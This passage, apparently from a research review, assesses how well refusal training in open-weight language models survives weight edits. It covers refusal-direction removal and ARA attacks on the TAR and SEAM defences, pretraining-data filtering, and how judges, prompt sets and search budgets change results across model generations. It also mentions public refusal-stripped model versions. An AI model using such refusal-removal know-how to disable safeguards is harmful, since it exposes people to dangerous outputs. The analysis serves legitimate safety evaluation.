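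The figures in the table may overstate the attack's success because it had many chances at each request. The researchers removed the direction from one layer at a time, at three strengths, and counted a request as broken if any of the 96 versions worked. As in Gu and colleagues' tests across layers, even rare errors by the judge can inflate such a count. Results for a single version, chosen in advance on other requests, are more informative. In a separate test with a different judge, one such version broke 58% of BeaverTails requests for SEAM and 6% for TAR, compared with 73% and 26% for all 96. SEAM therefore fails even against a single version, while TAR's failures depend largely on repeated attempts.

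TAR's result depends even more on the judge. With all 96 attempts on BeaverTails requests, the success rate was 26% under a judge built for HarmBench and 83% under the judge used for the table, which comes from the makers of BeaverTails. For the undefended model, the rates were 85% and 99%. The experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the exact prompts, but a gap of 57 points is large enough to change the conclusion from "TAR blocks most attacks" to "TAR blocks few". The paper also reports two different success rates for TAR on HarmBench requests, 33% and 77%, from what it describes as the same search.

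Even on the favourable figures, TAR lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%. Direction removal is a dense edit, and nobody appears to have tested whether a defence against fine-tuning resists an edit to a few coordinates or a single neuron.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A refusal prevents harm only if the model could otherwise have given a useful answer. Pretrained models already contain a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker usually only needs to remove the refusals, without teaching the model anything new. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) addresses this by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. If a model never learned how to do something, suppressing its refusals should not reveal how, whether the attacker edits one neuron or the whole residual stream.

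Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest that one can check whether the knowledge is really absent by fine-tuning the model on unrelated text, which should not bring it back. TAR failed this check because its developers had tried to suppress knowledge that the model already had. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so an attacker would have to supply the missing material and train on it, which takes more data and effort than removing a refusal.

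Filtering pretraining data suits narrow technical subjects, such as parts of biology, much better than harmful requests in general. Writing a threatening message or a fraudulent email takes only ordinary writing skill, which no developer could filter out. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Models would still have to refuse in these cases, so the fragility of refusals would still matter. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

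### Are newer models sturdier?

Developers might also have made refusals more robust over time without using any of these named defences. The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), an editing method, says that removing refusal directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on new ones. ARA adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that its outputs for harmful prompts look more like its outputs for harmless ones, without estimating a refusal direction.

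Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model using three or four kinds of direction removal, and also using ARA. Each method got an automated search of 100 attempts, with the same limit on how much the edit could change answers to harmless prompts. Young then used the WildGuard classifier to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

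| Older and newer model | Unedited | After direction removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The model pairs show no uniform trend. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best, since the newer model kept far more of its refusals than the older one after direction removal but not after ARA. In the larger Qwen pair, the gap after direction removal was no bigger than the gap between the unedited models, and ARA did worse on the newer model, contrary to the claim. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more than the older one before editing and about as little afterwards.

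The OLMo result also varied with the method. One kind of direction removal left 4% of refusals on the older model and 65% on the newer one, while another left 27% and 42%. Young cites as a possible explanation the link Labunets found between varied refusal openings and resistance to direction removal, but did not measure how either model represents refusal. Rescaling of block outputs can't explain much of the gap between the OLMo models, which only shrank from 61 points to 57 when Young corrected one method for the rescaling. The correction had a larger effect on Gemma 4, where it lowered refusals by 20 points but also lowered average ability by 21 points.

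### What changed the verdicts

The choice of prompts decided the result for Gemma. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and the other 772 came from public test sets. After direction removal, Gemma 4 refused 49.3 points more than Gemma 2 on the code prompts and 6.8 points less on the public ones. The combined figure is

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

so a study with only public prompts would have concluded that the newer Gemma was easier to edit. The OLMo increase appeared on both sets, though it was much larger on the public prompts (45 points against 5).

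Judges disagreed most about edited models. Young compared WildGuard with a list of refusal phrases, using a measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. For unedited models, κ between the phrase list and WildGuard was 0.73. For the edited versions of the larger models it was 0.40, while κ between two language-model judges was still 0.82. One cause of the lower agreement is that edited models often give long answers with a warning near the end. The phrase list counts these answers as refusals, and WildGuard counts them as compliance.

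When the phrase list covered only the first 100 tokens of a reply, its average refusal rate was within a point of WildGuard's. But its rate was too high for some models and too low for others, and for a typical edited model it differed from WildGuard's by 7 points, which is more than several of the differences between generations. Measuring harmful answers instead of refusals also changed one conclusion. Every method worked less well on the newer of the two larger Qwen models when measured by a HarmBench classifier, but one method worked better by WildGuard's refusal counts. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the agreement between the two language-model judges doesn't prove that they were right.

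The search budget introduced at least as much uncertainty. When Young repeated the search for the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, the share of prompts refused changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. In the repeat, the newer model's 14-point advantage after ARA disappeared. The larger pairs had only one search each. If their results vary as much as the small pair's, the OLMo increase after direction removal is the only difference between generations that clearly exceeds the variation, under either of the two reasonable estimates Young used. Changing how much edits could disturb the model also reversed the comparison between ARA and direction removal in three of the four larger pairs, at least on the prompts used for the search.

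A limited search for edits that remove refusals can make a model look more resistant than it is. Young also tested edited models published by other people. The best edit from Young's own search left Qwen3.8 27B refusing 14.0% of harmful prompts, while a public version refused 1.4%. Olmo 3.1 had kept far more refusals than its predecessor after direction removal, but it refused only 10.8% with Young's best edit and 0.7% in a public version. The public versions differed more from the original models on harmless text, but their average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions stayed within a point of the originals' scores.
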